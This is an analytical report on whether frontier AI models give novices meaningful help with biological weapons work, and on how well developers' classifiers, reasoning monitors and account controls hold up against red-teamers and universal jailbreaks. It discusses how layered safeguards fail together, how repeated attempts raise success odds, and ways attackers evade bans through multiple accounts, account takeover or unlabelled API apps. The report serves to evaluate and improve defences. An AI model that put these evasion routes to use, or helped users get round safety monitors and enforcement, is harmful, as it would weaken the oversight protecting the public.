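A better plan helps a novice only if they can carry it out. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory. Together, their tasks resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence, though they worked with a harmless virus used in gene therapy.

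Hong and colleagues randomly assigned about half the participants to use only the internet, while the rest could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Participants received no protocols or technical instruction, so they had to work out the method themselves and choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The models ran without safety classifiers, so those filters cannot explain a poor result, although the models may still have refused some requests because of their training.

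Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. AI users did better at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%, though the difference could be due to chance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider and statistically significant, 79.7% against 62.5%.

So few people finished that the main comparison could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues calculate that the study had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Experts and experienced forecasters had expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to finish the core tasks, so they overestimated both how well beginners would do and how much AI would help them.

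Partial progress gives more information. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached that step. Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the result they had planned to report. AI most likely gave a modest benefit, probably smaller than the improvement in Anthropic's written plans would suggest.

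Participants got good step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but they struggled with a cloning task that required them to analyse DNA sequences and choose the right fragments. The chat models often gave them the wrong sequences and materials. An agent that can run code might avoid some of these errors, since ChatGPT agent scored almost perfectly on SecureBio's fragment-design task.

An agent would help less with the physical work. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone than by reading. Heavier AI users were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, and by the end the AI group was less confident that the models were useful than at the start.

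ChatGPT agent launched during the trial, but Hong and colleagues do not include it in their list of models. They warn against using their results to estimate the effect of adding tools and software to a model, or the worst that the best systems could do. The trial is therefore good evidence against a dramatic effect from the chat models of mid-2025, but much weaker evidence about later agents.

### What novices leave unused

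By 2026, test scores had become a poor guide to what a novice could do with the models. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that models had quickly approached perfect scores on most public multiple-choice tests. In April 2026, SecureBio tested early versions of GPT-5.5 with the biological filters off and found that they beat every human expert score on its knowledge tests. The models' results on agentic tasks were strong but less conclusive.

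Testers can also get more from a model than a user can by asking it the same question many times and counting only the best answer. On a set of questions about engineering harmless organisms, Opus 4 averaged 0.45 out of 1. The score rose to 0.81 when Anthropic counted only the best of 30 answers to each question. Anthropic used the average because an attacker could not know which of the 30 answers was right.

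In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between models and their users more directly. They gave novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Some participants had only the internet, while others could use a research agent once an hour and several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

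Access to the models raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly 3.4 times. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. The benefit is still much larger than the one OpenAI found in its one-hour quizzes.

On several tests, though, the models did better without the novices.

| Test | Novices with models | Models alone |
|---|---|---|
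| Molecular biology | 25.3% | 49.2% |
| LAB-Bench, on practical research skills | 42.2% | 60.5% |
| Work with human pathogens | 41.3% | 41.1% on average |
| Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard general questions | 27.8% | 10.7% on average; 21.1% for the best model |

On the first two tests, copying the model's answer would have scored far above the participants' average. Most participants tried to check the models' answers, and about half were unsure what to believe when models disagreed. Checking is usually a good habit, but novices lose marks when they overrule a correct answer, and participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher.

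Humanity's Last Exam is the clear exception, but a few participants found some of its questions online, so Zhang and colleagues stopped collecting data on that test early. Some of the novices' apparent advantage on it may have come from finding those questions.

Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four tests with an expert comparison. On the virology test, they scored 27.7% and the experts scored 22.2%. The experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had up to an hour and a half, which makes the result less surprising.

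One result suggests that much of AI's benefit comes from finding sources. When Zhang and colleagues gave every participant in a long virology task the key scientific paper at the start, AI no longer seemed to help. The group with AI scored 53.4% and the group without it 58.2%, which is not a significant difference. The task had other problems, including a missing instruction, so this is only weak evidence. But it fits with SecureBio's finding that ChatGPT agent outperformed o3 mainly when the answer depended on a search.

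Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of the participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty with the models' safeguards. They used a language model to look for signs of difficulty in what participants wrote, so someone who met a refusal and didn't mention it would count as having had no trouble. This evidence is too weak to support their conclusion that current protections hardly reduce misuse.

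The labelling also seems unreliable. The same analysis labelled 24.7% of participants with AI as mentioning AI refusals, but also 22.1% of participants without it, who had no AI to refuse them. The study also used mostly models released before the stricter protections of 2025. Opus 4, which launched with ASL-3, was released halfway through the study, and only 11% of participants used it. The figure is therefore weak evidence of whether the classifiers on Opus 4 or ChatGPT agent would have stopped these people.

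### Whether an agent can replace the skilled user

An agent might supply some of the skill that novices lack. The closest test of this in 2026 involved biologists with PhD-level training, not novices. Anthropic's April system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes giving them 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a difficult virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each protocol for 18 possible mistakes, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

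Twelve biologists using Mythos Preview with search and research tools but without its safeguards made an average of 4.3 of these mistakes, compared with 6.6 for ten biologists using the older Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic also ran Mythos Preview five times as an agent with a wider set of tools and without a biologist. Those runs averaged 4.0 mistakes, and all five had overall scores at or above the middle of the range for the biologists using the same model.

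This means the agent's extra tools added little for a biologist, since a difference of 0.3 mistakes in groups of twelve and five is negligible. The result is more worrying when the user has no training, because the agent did about as well as the biologists without a biologist's help. On this evidence, a novice who could start such an agent and leave it to work might get a plan about as good as one a trained biologist would write with the model's help.

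This is limited evidence about what ordinary users could do. Anthropic's staff set up the agent, and a consumer product might not have the same tools or handle the task as well. The model also had its safeguards removed. Each of the agent's protocols still contained three to five fatal mistakes, which a novice would have to find. Anthropic adds that even experts would find a perfect protocol hard to carry out.

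Several of the experts who tested Mythos Preview thought it helped most in areas where the user knew least. One cautioned that the apparent benefit might be partly an illusion, because people are worse at noticing errors outside their own field.

Two months later, Anthropic tested whether skill in using AI could make up for missing specialist knowledge. Its system card for Claude Mythos 5 describes six teams, each pairing a biologist with an expert in using language models. The teams had 16 hours to design a way to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists were plant-disease specialists and three were general microbiologists. Two of the generalist teams produced better plans than all three specialist teams, and graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

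Six teams are too few to establish that specialist knowledge no longer matters, and even the generalists had PhDs. But every team had an expert in using AI, and developers are trying to build that kind of skill into agent products for everyone. If they succeed, ordinary users should get closer to what these teams achieved, at least for work done on a computer.

By mid-2026, AI models had not removed the need for expertise in developing chemical or biological weapons. In its chemical weapons tests, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was more helpful to people with more scientific expertise and to those better at drawing out its abilities. But non-experts still did significantly better with the model than with the internet alone. In a separate biological exercise, five teams that each included a biologist and a skilled AI user all produced plans with critical gaps.

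Anthropic expects better prompting and better software around the model to reduce some of the faults that hold back inexperienced users, particularly invented citations and dropping earlier constraints during long sessions. Agent products could bring those improvements to all their users. Anthropic made no such prediction about the model's other weaknesses, which included overcomplicated designs, overconfident plans and occasional arithmetic errors. A novice would still have to recognise those without help.

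## How reliably do the classifiers block harmful answers?

Anthropic's planning trial and the laboratory study by Hong and colleagues measured what novices could do when no classifiers were running. The public uses these models with classifiers on, so what people can get from them also depends on how often the classifiers fail to block a harmful answer. A system can score very well on a fixed set of test prompts and still fail against one person who finds the right method. Both companies have published such scores and have also reported what happened when they asked people to attack the system.

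### ChatGPT agent's scores, layer by layer

OpenAI tested each layer of the agent's protection separately. To test the model's training, it used two sets of risky prompts. Red-teamers with doctorates relevant to biosafety wrote one set while trying to get weaponization help or detailed dual-use instructions from the model. The other set resembled real users' requests, filtered to leave mostly dual-use and weaponization questions.

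OpenAI reported recall and precision for the two classifiers. Recall is the share of relevant items that a classifier catches, and precision is the share of flagged items that are relevant.

| Layer | Test material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Expert red-teamers' prompts | 87.9% safe responses |
| Refusal training | Risky prompts resembling real requests | 96.9% safe responses |
| Topical classifier | A sample resembling all traffic | 96.0% recall, 73.7% precision |
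| Reasoning monitor | Hard cases from biology conversations | 83.8% recall, 64.7% precision |

The reasoning monitor missed about one in six of the dangerous items in its test, and about one in three of its flags were false alarms. OpenAI deliberately made the test hard by including jailbreaks that had got past an earlier version of the monitor and items on the border between high-risk and low-risk dual-use biology. The monitor probably does better on ordinary material.

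To see what the layers might achieve together, suppose that 1,000 prompts like the expert red-teamers' reach the agent. The model answers 121 of them unsafely. The topical classifier recognises about 116 of those answers as biology and passes them on, and the reasoning monitor blocks about 97. That leaves about 24 that reach the user:

0.121 × (1 − 0.960 × 0.838) ≈ 0.024

On these figures, 2.4% of the prompts would succeed, or about one in 42.

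The calculation is only an illustration, because OpenAI measured the three layers on different material. The topical classifier's score comes from everyday traffic, where a conversation may mention biology only briefly. A full laboratory protocol should be easier to recognise. The monitor's score comes from cases that OpenAI chose partly because they had caused problems before.

The calculation also assumes that the layers fail independently, so that an answer that gets past the model's training is no more likely than any other to get past the monitor. Without that assumption, the share of prompts that succeed could, with the same scores, be anywhere from 0%, if the classifiers caught every unsafe answer the model gave, to 12.1%, if they missed every one.

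### When one method defeats every layer

The layers probably don't fail independently. The model and the reasoning monitor are both language models, so wording that hides a request's purpose from one may hide it from the other. An attacker who keeps changing a prompt until an answer appears is also searching for cases in which every layer fails at once, rather than choosing prompts at random.

An average success rate also doesn't show how the successes are spread. If a novice needs forty answers and each question has an independent 2.4% chance of getting through, the novice can expect about one answer and has practically no chance of getting all forty. But the average would also be 2.4% if 2.4% of attack methods worked on every question and the rest never worked. Anyone with one of the working methods would then get all forty answers. The developers' argument depends on such universal jailbreaks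 being rare, which an average over many prompts can't establish.

Even if every attempt is independent, repeated attempts make success more likely. A person who asked the same question 42 times, with a 2.4% chance of success each time, would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. After 100 attempts, the chance would be 91%. The main deterrent to trying again is the risk that OpenAI will notice the failed attempts and ban the user, so the classifiers need to be combined with account enforcement.

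FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, found a similar weakness in the agent's design. It spent 40 hours over two weeks attacking the agent for OpenAI and found three partial vulnerabilities, each of which let an attack through some layers of protection but not all. It warned that the protection relied so heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning and tool use that this monitoring could be a single point of failure. FAR.AI still thought this was better than checking only the final answer, because the reasoning gives the monitor more evidence about what the model is trying to do. It also found the agent more resistant to biological jailbreaks than comparable models it had tested.

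### Why test-set precision does not carry over to real users

The reasoning monitor's precision of 64.7% does not mean that about two in three of the people it blocks were asking for something dangerous. Precision depends on how common dangerous requests are in whatever the classifier is reading:

precision = (recall × *p*) ÷ (recall × *p* + false alarm rate × (1 − *p*))

Here *p* is the share of conversations that are dangerous, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless conversations that the classifier flags. Suppose a monitor has OpenAI's recall of 83.8% and a hypothetical false alarm rate of 1%.

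| | Test set: 1,000 dangerous and 1,000 harmless | Traffic: 100 dangerous in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous conversations flagged | 838 | 84 |
| Harmless conversations flagged | 10 | 9,999 |
| Precision | 98.8% | 0.8% |

The monitor is equally good in both columns, but in the second, more than 99% of the people it flags have done nothing wrong.

OpenAI's test also differed from real traffic in a way that works in the opposite direction. Its harmless items included many borderline ones, and a monitor should make fewer mistakes on plainly harmless ones, such as a schoolchild's question about cells. The two differences don't cancel out predictably, so the 64.7% can't be converted into a figure for real users. The topical classifier's 73.7% should carry over better, since OpenAI measured it on a sample resembling production traffic. At that rate, about a quarter of what the classifier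 passes on isn't biology.

In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI estimated that about 8.6 in every 100,000 conversation turns with its GPT-5.6 Sol model would break its harassment policy. Attempts to make biological weapons are presumably much rarer. OpenAI adds that its automatic labels may be imprecise for rare behaviour, so violations are hard to count.

Cunningham and colleagues measured a 0.05% refusal rate on Claude's traffic. This is useful evidence about how rarely the classifiers interrupt people, but almost no evidence about how many dangerous requests they miss, because a classifier that never flagged anything would have a refusal rate of zero.

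### What red-teamers found in ChatGPT agent

Before launch, OpenAI gave 16 specialists a test version of the agent with early versions of its monitors. Each chose a scoring rubric based on steps in OpenAI's threat model and tried to score as highly as possible. They submitted 110 sets of conversations they considered unsafe. They also submitted 69 they thought were safe but worth a second look, including 25 in which the agent seemed too cautious.

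Of the 179 submissions, 16 scored above OpenAI's internal threshold for biological risk. OpenAI reports that before launch it patched the monitors or changed the product to address some of these, and decided on review that its policy allowed the content in the rest.

The specialists decided what to submit, so the total of 179 depends on how selective they were and leaves out the attempts they abandoned. Some of the 16 also turned out to be permitted answers. For these reasons, 16 in 179, or 9%, is not a failure rate. Skilled people did get worrying material out of an early version, and OpenAI then changed the system they had tested.

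The UK AI Security Institute found more serious problems. It first tested o3 with an earlier set of protections. Over four rounds of attack and repair, it found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of the agent. OpenAI patched all seven and planned to send the institute the updated system for more testing.

The institute could read OpenAI's content policy and the monitors' reasoning, which an outside attacker could not, so this was a harsher test than most real attacks would be. But the institute found seven universal attacks in four rounds, which suggests that repairing one weakness often left others. It had not yet tested the repaired system when OpenAI published these results, and repairs that stop the known attacks may not stop new ones.

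### GPT-5: the same monitors and more attackers

OpenAI did not retest its two monitors when it used them with GPT-5, and the GPT-5 system card repeats the scores it had published for the agent. The new evidence concerns the model's training and attempts to break the whole system.

OpenAI trained GPT-5 with a method it calls safe completions, which focuses on whether an answer is safe instead of whether the user's intentions are good. The reasoning model gave safe responses to 92.1% of the expert red-teamers' prompts, compared with 82.9% for o3 and 87.9% for ChatGPT agent. On the prompts resembling real requests, it scored 95.7%, slightly below ChatGPT agent. If 92.1% replaces 87.9% in the earlier calculation, the share of prompts that succeed falls from 2.4% to 1.5%, though the same reservations apply.

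In a direct comparison, red-teamers judged GPT-5's behaviour safer than o3's 60% of the time, give or take about seven points, which is a real but modest improvement. Four other groups tried to break through the safeguards.

| Testers | Effort | What they found | How the monitoring did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 people with biology doctorates | About 380 hours over 10 days | 46 possible jailbreaks, 3 of them with specific and practically useful information | Would have blocked all 3 |
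| FAR.AI | 80 hours over a week | Several partial weaknesses and one possible route past the monitoring | Missed that one, but the answers were much worse |
| Participants in Gray Swan's online red-teaming arena | 28,367 attempts | 277 high-quality jailbreaks, or 0.98% of attempts | Would have blocked 58 of a sample of 60 |
| UK AI Security Institute | Not stated | Several jailbreaks that beat the model's training without weakening its answers | Missed one |

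The model's training failed at least some of the time in all four exercises, and OpenAI relied on the monitor to stop the resulting answers, which it mostly did. The monitor would have let through two answers in the Gray Swan sample, but neither was dangerous. OpenAI's grading rubrics had wrongly marked them as dangerous.

The Gray Swan result of 58 out of 58 is weaker evidence than it sounds, though. OpenAI sorted the 277 jailbreaks into six types and checked ten examples of each. Attacks of the same type are likely to succeed or fail together, so the sample is closer to six separate tests than to sixty. OpenAI's phrase "would have been blocked" also suggests that it ran the monitor on the answers afterwards. If so, the testers didn't see the monitor block anything and had no reason to look for answers it would miss.

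The one jailbreak that got the institute past every layer matters more than the averages. OpenAI was still patching it when it published the card on launch day. The company argued that anyone developing such an attack would have triggered many flags and eventually lost their account. That may be true, but in this case OpenAI was relying on account enforcement to make up for a failure of its classifiers.

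### Anthropic's two challenges

Anthropic's largest red-teaming exercises used versions of its classifiers that it never deployed. In the earlier exercise, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants had to get answers to ten forbidden questions. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent about 4,700 hours on it, with a plausible range of 3,200 to 7,400.

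No participant got all ten answers at even half the detail an unrestricted model would give. When Sharma and colleagues required detail similar to the unrestricted model's, the best participant got six. The result is impressive, but the prototype had an unfair advantage because it refused nearly half of ordinary traffic.

The later exercise was a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic reports that 339 people got past the classifiers on the first question and that four of them, or 1.2%, did so on all eight. Those four took at least 33 hours each and averaged 50. The share of all entrants who finished must have been lower than 1.2%, because the 339 excludes everyone who failed the first question.

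Even the winners' methods did not work automatically on every question. After answering seven, the fastest of them still needed three hours of active work for the eighth. On the sixth question, all the winners needed at least 40 rounds of feedback from the automatic grader. A novice building a weapon would have no grader to confirm that an answer was right, so the 50-hour average probably understates how long an unaided beginner would take. The average would not apply to a beginner who got a finished jailbreak from one of the experts.

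Anthropic also compared the detail in successful jailbroken answers with that in a helpful-only model's answers. Averaged over the eight questions, the jailbroken answers scored 4.8 points and the helpful-only answers 7.0. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many jailbreaks weaken a model even when they get past the classifiers.

The comparison is weak evidence. As Anthropic acknowledges, participants moved on as soon as they reached the pass mark, so most of their scores are at or just above it. On one question, the jailbroken answers scored higher than the unguarded model's. Participants might have closed the gap on other questions if they had kept going.

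Anthropic acknowledges limits on how far these results apply to the product. The classifiers it deployed with Opus 4 were smaller than those in the public challenge, and it designed them to refuse fewer harmless requests, so they may be easier to bypass. They also guard against biological weapons, while the challenge covered chemical ones, and Sharma and colleagues had found that some questions are much easier to jailbreak than others.

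### Block rates for the classifiers Anthropic planned to release

Shortly before launch, Anthropic ran automated tests on its release candidate, the version it expected to deploy. It counted an item as blocked if the classifiers stopped either the prompt or the model's answer.

| Test material | Blocked |
|---|---|
| WMDP, a public set of questions that stand in for weapons-related knowledge | 64.6% |
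| Virology Capabilities Test | 72.3% |
| Material from Anthropic's own biological uplift trial | 100% |
| 10,000 disguised versions of 25 harmful biology questions | 99.7% |
| Successful attacks from earlier bug-bounty testing | 98.3% |

The two lowest figures, for WMDP and the Virology Capabilities Test, are the least worrying. Both tests leave out the most dangerous material to avoid spreading it, and Anthropic had not aimed to block everything in either. A much higher score might even have been a bad sign, because the classifiers would have been blocking more questions with ordinary scientific uses.

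The release candidate's 98.3% block rate is the best evidence that it was no weaker than its predecessors. Anthropic's earlier system, which had withstood thousands of hours of red-teaming, blocked 93.1% of the same attacks. The share that got through fell from 6.9% to 1.7%, even though the new classifiers were smaller.

Both the highest jailbreak scores measure resistance to known attacks. The 10,000 disguised questions came from applying known methods to only 25 original questions. OpenAI's models also do well on this kind of test. ChatGPT agent, with its training alone, gave safe responses 98.7% to 99.6% of the time on StrongREJECT, which applies known jailbreaks to questions about other kinds of harm.

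People inventing new attacks had more success. Before launch, participants in Anthropic's bug bounty and other red-teaming found several methods that could extract information related to biological weapons. The answers were usually, but not always, much worse than an unguarded model's. Anthropic found an effective fix for each method, but it could not have told from its block rates on the automated tests how many such methods people would find.

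### How much retraining can repair

Anthropic's strongest evidence that it can fix a weakness quickly is its retraining experiment, in which the success rate of later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%. The second half of the data contained roughly 8,000 prompts, so successful attacks would have dropped from about 880 to about 42.

For the experiment, Anthropic took prompts from the red-teaming of Sharma and colleagues' prototype and divided them by date. Many of the later prompts probably refined methods from the earlier ones, since people were attacking the same system for the same prizes. The experiment therefore shows that retraining works well against variations on a known method, but it is a weaker test of whether retraining would stop a new one.

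The retraining that repaired the classifier also made it wrongly block about one-fifth more of the advanced biology questions. Anthropic suggested training on more harmless biology as a remedy but did not report trying it.

### What a working jailbreak was worth to novices

A successful jailbreak is dangerous only if the answers it produces are good enough to use. Anthropic tested this with 24 people with scientific or technical backgrounds but no biology experience. They had up to 16 hours, spread over two or three days, to write a complete plan for acquiring an infectious virus. People with extensive biosecurity experience graded the plans.

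Anthropic divided the participants into three groups of eight. One group had only internet search, and another also had a model without safeguards. The last group had a model with safeguards and a tool that applied a jailbreak whenever the model refused. An expert red-teamer had developed the jailbreak, so these novices didn't need any skill in getting past the classifiers.

The group with the jailbreak did about as well as the group with only internet search. The group with the unguarded model did significantly better than both. The jailbreak got the model to answer, but the answers apparently weren't good enough to improve anyone's plan.

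However, with only eight people per group, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. To have an 80% chance of being detected in groups this small, a difference must be about 1.5 times the usual spread in people's scores. OpenAI designed its novice quizzes to detect a difference of 0.6 times the spread, which it already considered large. The finding that the unguarded model helped more is firmer, because that difference was large enough to detect even with eight people per group.

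Technical faults also made it hard at first for the group with the jailbreak to reach the model and the tool, so Anthropic gave them an extra day. Anthropic confirmed that the group could use the tool to get relevant answers, but it is hard to know whether the extra day fully made up for the disruption.

More importantly, Anthropic tested only one jailbreak, and it warns against assuming that others would weaken a model as much. The UK institute's results justify that warning. Several of its jailbreaks for GPT-5 left the model's abilities intact, although OpenAI's monitor caught all but one of them. The trial is good evidence that some jailbreaks that look successful are nearly useless to a beginner, but it can't show that jailbroken models in general are harmless.

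### How long experts need to break the safeguards

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, provides a common measure across companies. The institute records how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak that produces answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. By the time of the report, it had found such a jailbreak for every system it had tested.

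One evaluation compared the safeguards against biological misuse in two unnamed leading models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the earlier model's safeguards using a publicly known weakness, and the attack then worked on 98% of harmful requests. Breaking the later model's safeguards took more than seven hours and a new, complex attack, which worked on 89% of harmful requests.

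That is roughly a 40-fold increase in effort. The British government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, presents it as an improvement "between model generations". The figure comes from one pair of models, though, and a search that ends at a published weakness will always look fast. The institute also found that progress was very uneven:

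- Between two recent models from different companies, the time needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse differed at least tenfold. The weaker one took 30 minutes.
- On one model, experts needed five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for another kind of harmful request.
- An open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify, took 20 minutes.

More capable models were not noticeably harder to break. In a public attack competition, general capability explained only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance to attack. The institute thinks the strength of the safeguards depends mostly on how much work a company puts into them. Biology is among the best-defended areas because a few companies decided to defend it. A company that made less effort could release an equally capable model with much weaker protection.

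The institute's seven hours and the 50 hours that Anthropic's winners averaged are not directly comparable, because the questions, systems and standards for success differed. The institute's experts also attack safeguards professionally, while Anthropic's challenge was open to the public. The institute expects a novice would take far longer than its staff to develop a similar attack.

Even 50 hours is short compared with a weapons project that lasts weeks or months. These delays protect the public mainly by limiting how many people can find a jailbreak and by giving the developer a chance to notice someone trying.

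### Results from 2026

Anthropic's staged classifiers, which combine a probe with a larger classifier, seem to have held up better than its earlier designs. Cunningham and colleagues report that in more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming, no attack got answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an undefended model would give. They built the system for production and kept its refusal rate low, so this result is more relevant to real products than Sharma and colleagues' result from a prototype.

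However, an attack counted as successful only if it answered all eight questions fully. One that answered seven fully, or all eight in less detail, might still help someone a great deal. Anthropic also acknowledged that outsiders had found some universal jailbreaks by February 2026.

OpenAI's 2026 models also had mixed results, and the clearest published failure is in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes targeted red-teaming in biology and cybersecurity before the model's April release. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the UK institute still found a universal jailbreak for the cybersecurity safeguards in six hours, and that it could not verify OpenAI's final fix. The biology safeguards are separate and may be stronger, so they might not have failed as quickly.

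In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The number of hours an expert needs to find a jailbreak is a less useful measure of safety once software can do much of the searching, because an attacker may find it easier to buy computing time than to acquire expertise.

Developers can also automate the search for jailbreaks. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and treated it as High in biology. To look for universal jailbreaks, it used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours, or about 80 years, on a single A100 processor. Even a search that long is reassuring only if it covers the kinds of attack that outsiders will think of. OpenAI planned to continue searching after launch, and to reproduce, fix and retest each jailbreak that people reported. It also gave two of the three GPT-5.6 models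 classifiers that read the model's internal activations, an approach similar to Anthropic's probes.

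## Can account controls tell dangerous users from legitimate ones?

However long a developer searches for jailbreaks, other people will find some it missed, so it also needs to notice who is using them. A real-time classifier is poorly suited to this because it judges one exchange at a time. A reviewer can learn little about someone from a single question about growing a virus, but could learn a good deal more from forty asked over two months, each following up the last failed experiment. Both companies expect a weapons project to involve a series of questions something like this.

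Suppose a company sends an account to human reviewers after three flags, and three people each have 40 exchanges with the model. The first is a casual user, and the monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of their exchanges (the rates here are invented). The second is an attacker with a jailbreak that hides nine in ten requests from the monitor. The third is a virologist working on a vaccine. The monitor flags the virologist as often as the attacker, because OpenAI's taxonomy puts detailed laboratory help in the high-risk class whatever its purpose.

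| User | Chance of a flag per exchange | At least one flag in 40 exchanges | At least three flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual user | 0.1% | 3.9% | About 0.001% |
| Attacker | 10% | 98.5% | 78% |
| Virologist | 10% | 98.5% | 78% |

Waiting for a third flag spares nearly all casual users and still catches most attackers, but it doesn't help distinguish the attacker from the virologist. The calculation also assumes that the monitor has an independent chance of catching each request. A jailbreak that got past the monitor every time would produce no flags.

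### From a flag to a ban

At OpenAI, an automated flag can lead to human review and then to a ban or, in extreme cases that the company doesn't define, a report to the police.

During red-teaming of ChatGPT agent before its launch, OpenAI tested its enforcement process on two days of the red-teamers' traffic. The process put every red-teamer active on those days in the queue for high-risk human review, and staff reviewed and banned all of their accounts.

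So the process works from end to end when the users are blatant. These users were about as blatant as users can be, since OpenAI had asked them to extract as much dangerous material as they could and they had no obvious reason to fear a ban. OpenAI doesn't give the number of accounts. If they belonged to the 16 specialists who were hunting for jailbreaks, a process that caught all 16 could still miss about one such user in six, at the usual 95% confidence level.

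The test also did not measure how often legitimate users would be wrongly accused. It included no legitimate users, so a system that banned every account it examined would have passed.

Attackers can spread a project over several accounts so that each shows only a short history, or take over a stranger's account and inherit its clean record. OpenAI had listed both among the tactics it expected attackers to try. It also listed returning after a ban, the problem behind Stein-Perlman's doubt about bans. The test, as OpenAI describes it, involved none of these tactics, and OpenAI reports no results for its measures against returning users.

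Some better evidence suggests that attackers reveal themselves by triggering blocks. When participants in Gray Swan's arena attacked GPT-5, the system blocked them once every four messages on average, according to OpenAI. At that rate, a novice asking forty questions would be blocked about ten times. But those participants were inventing jailbreaks, which takes many failed attempts. A novice who got a working jailbreak from someone else would avoid most of those failures and the blocks they trigger.

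In real traffic, the problem for reviewers is how many innocent users are flagged. OpenAI acknowledges this most clearly for cybersecurity, where it uses the same two-stage design as in biology. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the second-stage monitor has a precision of 37.1% on users' prompts and 24.1% on the model's responses, so about three in four of the responses it flagged were acceptable. As with the biology monitor, these figures come from deliberately hard cases and won't carry over to real traffic. OpenAI lists among its remaining risks that false alarms add to the reviewers' workload and can delay the discovery of a malicious user.

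In the enforcement sections of its system cards for ChatGPT agent, GPT-5 and GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI doesn't report how many accounts it has banned or what share of flagged users turned out to be harmless. Without those numbers, outsiders can't tell even roughly how many accounts the human reviewers see each week.

Efforts to disguise a request are a better sign of an attacker than the topic, which probably can't separate an attacker from a virologist. A vaccine researcher seldom has reason to hide what they are asking, though one whom the filters have repeatedly blocked might try. OpenAI seems to look for such efforts. It watches for signs that software developers are trying to get round its biological safeguards, and in cybersecurity it weighs a user's apparent intent and any escalation towards harm. Anthropic's published cases of dual-use research show how hard the judgement can be, since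 the people it banned were reportedly researchers too.

### Who is on the other end

All of this assumes that the company can see a user's history, which depends on how the user reaches the model.

Account controls are easier to apply to ChatGPT accounts than to the API, which lets other companies build OpenAI's models into their own software. GPT-5 raised this harder problem because it was the first model that OpenAI both treated as High in biology and offered through the API. For example, a homework app with 50,000 pupils would send all their questions to OpenAI under the app's own key, so one dangerous user would look like a few unusual requests from a respectable customer. Cutting off the key would punish all 50,000 pupils for what one of them did, but doing nothing would leave that person free to continue.

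OpenAI added a field called safety_identifier, in which the developer gives each end user a label. When OpenAI detects malicious use under a label, it starts an automated and human review. OpenAI may hold back answers to that user until the monitor has checked them, or refuse all the user's future requests, without affecting other users.

The field was optional at first. OpenAI planned to recommend it to developers after seeing repeated requests for harmful biological information, and said it might withdraw access from those who declined. It could therefore start building a history of the individual only after those requests had begun. The label also identifies a person only as reliably as the app's own sign-up process does. If the homework app lets anyone register with a new email address, a banned pupil can return within a minute under a new label.

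Sometimes the developer is the attacker. OpenAI may require payment or identity details before giving a developer full access, and it can suspend developers who seem to be evading the safeguards. It acknowledges that it can be hard to tell whether a developer or one of the developer's users is responsible for a harmful request. OpenAI says its red-teaming validated the system for distinguishing them, but the API results it reports are counts of jailbreaks and don't show how often the system identified the responsible party correctly.

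Some business customers have an agreement under which OpenAI stores none of the model's output. OpenAI still screens that output for biological and chemical danger as the model produces it, and can act on what it finds. But reviewers can't go back and read past conversations, so account controls for these customers are limited to what OpenAI can do at the time of each request.

Anthropic has the same difficulty, because its retention and privacy rules limit its offline monitoring. By April 2026 it had completed an internal report on how changes to its data-retention policies could improve its safeguards. Retention is presumably more than a minor constraint, since Anthropic had made the report a formal goal.

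Customers can also use Claude through other companies' cloud services. In 2025 Anthropic said its real-time classifiers and its rules for exempting customers were the same everywhere, but offline monitoring and rapid repair had "some technical implementation differences" between environments. It didn't say what the differences were.

| Route to the model | What the developer can examine | What it can do about a suspicious user |
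|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT account | One account's conversations over time | Review, ban, and look for the same person elsewhere |
| App that labels its users | Requests grouped by the app's labels | Delay answers or refuse one user's requests |
| App without labels | The app's combined traffic | Ask for labels, or restrict the whole app |
| Customer with no data retention | Each output as it appears | Act at once, with no stored output to review later |
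| Claude on another company's cloud | Live exchanges, plus offline monitoring that varies in its technical details | Apply the same classifiers and exemption rules |

### Letting the biologists back in

Under trusted access, the company verifies a user, such as a virologist, beforehand and then stops treating every protocol they ask about as a warning sign. If this works, it undoes much of the damage that broad filters do to research and removes many false alarms from the reviewers' queue.

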